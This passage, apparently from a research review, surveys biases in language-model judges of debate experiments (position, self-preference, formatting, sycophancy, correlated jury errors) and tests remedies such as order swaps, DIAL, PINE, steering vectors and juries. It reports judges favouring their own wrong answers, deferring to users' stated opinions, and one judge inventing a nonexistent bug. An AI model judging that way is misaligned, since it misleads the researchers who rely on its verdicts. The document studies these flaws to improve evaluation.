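The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts differ. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Sadman Kabir Soumik tested this on five judges. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, agreement with human verdicts rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

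Differences in scoring explain much of this contrast. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but four of the five judges rarely did so without the swap, so the ties it added brought their verdicts closer to people's. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is always better, so every tie counts as a mistake. A tie would also be a mistake in a debate with a known answer.

The log-odds formula shows what a tie throws away. Suppose the judge's two verdicts are independent draws. The odds that both are right rather than both wrong are

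e^(*m* + *b*) × e^(*m* − *b*) = e^(2*m*),

so the bias *b* cancels. When the verdicts agree, they are right σ(2*m*) of the time, or 88% if *m* = 1, however biased the judge is. But a strong bias means that they seldom agree:

| Bias *b* | Verdicts agree | Agreeing verdicts that are right | Accuracy if a coin settles the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 29% | 88% | 61% |
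| 3 | 13% | 88% | 55% |

The last column equals the accuracy of a single reading in random order, so the second reading doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles the ties, though it does show which verdicts to trust. A judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge*, which seems to have changed its verdict on 91% of pairs, would produce a winner in only 9% of cases.

Verdicts that disagree still contain information. A strongly biased judge will usually pick the favoured position both times, which counts as a tie, but its log-odds will be more extreme when the right answer is in that position. Averaging an answer's log-odds over the two orders cancels the bias, as in the earlier example, so an experimenter who can read the judge's probabilities should use that average to choose the winner. This takes two readings of every transcript, the same as declaring ties.

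A stronger judge also reduces order effects. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping the order of the answers on LLMBar changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of the verdicts from four much more accurate MiniMax models.

### Simultaneous turns, statistical correction and PINE

If debaters write their turns simultaneously, neither has the advantage of replying to the other within a round, and researchers can swap the debaters' order throughout the transcript. Simultaneous turns don't reduce the judge's preference for arguments in a particular position on the page, and debaters lose a chance to answer each other. Carro and colleagues tested both simultaneous and sequential turns in 2025, but they also assigned sides differently in each format, so researchers can't tell from the results what effect simultaneous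 turns have alone.

Statistical correction needs fewer repeated judgments. In DIAL, Cai and colleagues give each judge its own order effect:

log-odds that judge *k* prefers *i* to *j* = *s*ₖᵢ − *s*ₖⱼ ± *b*ₖ.

Here *s*ₖᵢ is the score that judge *k* implicitly gives to model *i*, and the sign is positive when model *i*'s answer comes first. Fitting this equation to many comparisons estimates the scores and the order effect together. DIAL then adjusts the judges' shared preferences towards a small set of human verdicts, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

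Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. In one test, they showed five order-sensitive judges the pairs in one order, swapping only 5%. A ranking that ignored the order became much worse at predicting new human verdicts. DIAL stayed stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

DIAL could therefore save almost half the judgments needed to judge every pair twice, but it needs many comparisons among the same models, and it corrects their ranking rather than the verdict on a particular debate. To correct a single verdict, an experimenter would have to subtract the judge's average *b* and assume that the bias is the same in every debate. The method also fails with some experimental designs. If every model faces the same baseline and the baseline always comes second, a bias towards the first answer looks exactly like a weak baseline.

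PINE alters the judge model's one-way attention and its record of each word's position, so that neither answer counts as the first. Swapping the answers should then not change the verdict. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested PINE indirectly. They applied it to Qwen1.5-32B and had that model criticise the verdicts of an ordinary judge, which could then revise them. After three rounds, GPT-4o-mini as judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 83.1% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone and 64.8% when another copy of GPT-4o-mini was the critic. But the main comparison has no Qwen critic without PINE, so the improvement may come from using Qwen as the critic rather than from PINE.

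PINE also suits separate answers better than debates, because a judge has to know which speech came first to see which argument a rebuttal answers. PINE might still work on opening statements that the debaters wrote simultaneously.

### Changing names and wording

Hiding the speakers' names is easy and removes the effect of labels that Chae and colleagues measured, but the judge may still favour its own text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small changes of wording would reduce this preference. Models answered questions about long passages, gave their reasons, and then judged their own unlabelled answer against another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

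A third model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The results for four of the nine judges were:

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Recognised its own answer | Change in accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.3 points |
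| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.1 points |

Worse writing probably doesn't explain the gains. Human annotators saw no difference in quality, and the synonyms had less effect on judges that were comparing two other models' answers. Mahbub and Feng think the gains came from the judges becoming less able to recognise their own text. This explanation is doubtful for Mistral, whose recognition fell by about one point while its accuracy on its own mistakes rose by almost seven.

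A judge that picks its own answer less often will also reject more of its own right answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. It fell most, by 2.8 points, for DeepSeek-V3, which strongly preferred its own wrong answers.

Heavier rewriting made the bias worse. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, a judge picks the answer it agrees with. That explains why some preference remains, but not why it grew. Judges may also weaken the reasoning in answers they disagree with when they paraphrase them.

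Rewriting has a particular drawback in debate, because replacing a word in a verified quotation with a synonym would make it fail the check. Mahbub and Feng also altered only one of the two answers in each of these tests, whereas an experimenter would want to treat both debaters alike.

### Replacing or steering the judge

Mahbub and Feng recommend that models not judge their own output. Using a judge from another family avoids this problem at no extra cost if an equally capable one is available. That judge may still prefer one debater's style, and it has its own beliefs about the answer. Yang and colleagues warn that changing the judge alters ability and several biases at once, and none of their judges was best on all four datasets. Running both judges on the same transcripts would at least show which verdicts depend on the choice of judge.

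In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a judge's preference for its own writing by changing its internal activations. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and the researchers used the majority verdict of three other models as the reference. They computed a "steering vector" by subtracting the judge's average activations on biased votes from its average on unbiased votes. Adding this vector to the activations should push the judge towards unbiased voting. They also learned a vector by gradient descent, and tested both kinds with each summary's author labelled and with it hidden.

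The last column below applies their results to a made-up set of 100 votes, of which 30 wrongly favour the judge's own summary, 40 rightly favour it and 30 rightly favour the rival:

| Intervention | Biased votes reversed | Right votes for itself reversed | Right votes for the rival reversed | Right votes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 70 |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% | 56 |
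| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% | 57 |
| Learned vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% | 21 |
| Learned vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred votes | 49% | 11% | 8% | 78 |

The averaged vectors' 97% correction rate for biased votes is misleading on its own, because they reversed nearly every vote for the judge's own summary, deserved or not. They mostly made the judge prefer the rival summary. Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased votes but left most of the correct ones unchanged. A prompt reminding the judge about self-preference corrected no biased votes.

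### Removing opinions and asking for checks

Most of the useful evidence on remedies for sycophancy comes from experiments designed for other purposes. The simplest remedy is to delete the user's view from the prompt and give the speakers neutral names. In Farzi and colleagues' experiment, judges blamed the attacker about 8 points more often under a username than under the label "Me", which gives some idea of the benefit. However, deleting the user's view deprives the judge of real evidence when the user is well informed. Deletion also can't easily remove opinions within the speeches, such as a debater's claim that most experts agree.

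Requiring the judge to check each claim works best when the check is simple. In Khan and colleagues' study, a program had already checked the quotations and marked them, and the judge began to use the marks once the prompt explained them clearly. Elasky and colleagues' gpt-oss judge had to check code itself, and it dismissed a valid criticism by citing a special case that the code didn't contain. If a program can test a claim, giving the judge the result is probably safer than asking it to check.

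Telling a judge to be independent can make it worse. One of Elasky and colleagues' judges, told to verify code independently, invented a bug after both debaters had correctly approved the program. *SLMJury* tested 16 small models as judges of whether solutions matched a reference answer, and found that instructions about strictness can also change accuracy. Telling Phi-4-mini to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, but the same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Instructions to be independent should therefore be tested on cases where the debaters are right as well as cases where they are wrong.

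### Nine methods on five judges

Soumik compared a plain prompt with eight other methods, including scoring rubrics, written reasoning, repeated sampling and combinations of methods. The table gives the change in agreement with the reference verdicts, in percentage points, for three of them. "Combined" means the judge reasons and fills in a rubric in both orders, and differing verdicts count as a tie.

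| Judge | MT-Bench: swap | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: swap | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

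Soumik mainly recommends the combined method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at about 15 times the price. For debates with a right answer, the LLMBar results are the better guide, and they support using written reasoning alone. That method needs only one call and did not lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark, although several of the gains are too small to be reliable.

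Soumik tested for position bias with pairs of identical texts, allowing ties. Every judge scored 0.04 or less, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer, and Soumik calls this negligible. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had already found that judges with little bias on identical texts can still respond to order when the texts differ. Soumik's MT-Bench results also suggest this, since swapping the order of the answers raised the share of ties from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o and from 4% to 17% for Llama.

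Formatting had a much larger effect. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. One of the two people was Soumik, so the human figure is only a rough guide.

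The comparison between style and position isn't quite fair, because a judge can easily see that two identical texts deserve a tie. Soumik showed the style pairs in both orders, so those results could measure position bias more fairly. Even so, the style effect is large enough to matter in cross-play, where one debater may use more headings and lists than the other. Written reasoning only partly reduced the effect, to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude. Requiring both debaters to write plain prose would prevent this difference without using extra resources.

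### When judges confer

Adding judges might seem to be a general remedy, but discussion among them can make verdicts less stable. In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, a judge scored two answers, a critic responded, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. The researchers then swapped the answers, or added a claim that most people preferred one of them, and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same. On MT-Bench, the results for the judge alone, after one round and after three were:

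| Judge and critic | Same verdict after an order swap | Same verdict after a claimed majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and a copy | 79% → 67% → 65% | 75% → 67% → 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and a copy | 81% → 77% → 73% | 78% → 76% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and a copy | 82% → 72% → 72% | 75% → 72% → 72% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 77% → 75% → 75% | 73% → 72% → 73% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-V3 | 77% → 59% → 62% | 73% → 64% → 68% |

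Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, mostly in the first round. Their figures don't fully establish this, because they include every changed verdict, in either direction, and a critic that readily objects will also cause random changes. Running the same discussion twice without a swap would show how many verdicts change anyway.

A "meta-judge" that reads several judges' separate verdicts before deciding was about as consistent as a single judge. On a second dataset, however, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 79.3% to 85.4% when the order was swapped and the meta-judge read verdicts from four judges, which takes five model calls instead of one.

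Discussion also lowered accuracy in *SLMJury*. Groups of three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. The best group reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for a single copy of the same model. Yang and colleagues found large gains when a weak judge conferred with a strong one, but the best pair that included Qwen3-4B reached 89.7%, slightly below the 90.0% that its partner, GLM-5.1, scored alone. The weak judge may have adopted the strong one's verdicts.

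### Why more votes add so little

Having judges vote separately avoids the problems of discussion, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three reached 89.61%, while its best member alone reached 89.55% with a third of the calls. These judges could see a reference answer, which a debate judge can't.

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly jurors' errors go together. They treat each question as having its own probability *q* that a juror will get it right. Across questions, *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters

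α = *p*(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − *p*)(1/ρ − 1),

where *p* is a single juror's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between errors. When ρ is near zero, *q* is close to *p* on every question, and voting removes many mistakes. When ρ is near 1, *q* is close to 0 or 1. The jurors are then nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and extra votes repeat what the first one said.

If three independent jurors are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If the correlation between jurors (ρ) is 0.7, the majority is right only 80.5% of the time, and at 0.95 it is barely more accurate than a single juror. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated samples of a Qwen3 judge and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Their formula predicted juries' accuracy on that benchmark with a median error of 0.8 points, while assuming independence gave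 an error of 7.8 points.

Juries of different models also did worse than independent voting would predict. This result is consistent with the theoretical case for juries, which depends on their members making independent errors, and with Carro and colleagues' finding that panels can preserve a shared false belief. Before paying for a jury, an experimenter can estimate ρ from a small set of debates with known answers.

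### What a debate experiment should report

A single accuracy figure can hide all three biases. The following details would let readers look for each one:

| Bias | What to report |
|---|---|
| Position | Accuracy with the honest side first and second, all four outcomes of the order swap, and verdicts that change when the same order is repeated |
| Preference for own text | The model in every role, including any that selects drafts, and win rates with a judge from another family |
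| Preference for own answer | The judge's answer before the debate, the right answers it abandoned and the wrong ones it corrected |
| Sycophancy | The full prompt, including any stated opinion or earlier verdict, and the results without it |
| Shared bias in a panel | Each judge's separate vote and the correlation between their errors |

Experimenters should also report how often debaters concede. In consultancy, they should report separately how often the judge believed consultants who were right and how often it believed those who were wrong, because a judge that agrees with everyone will look accurate whenever most consultants are right.

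Yang and colleagues add that reports should include the raw outputs and a description of how the program handles verdicts it can't read. In their own discussion experiment, the program recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as "A" without counting them, so nobody can tell how much of the change in accuracy between the first and final verdicts came from the discussion.

Speeches in a sequential debate can't be swapped, so experimenters should assign sides and speaking turns at random and report the win rate for each turn. They should also report whether verdicts change when only the speakers' names are changed.
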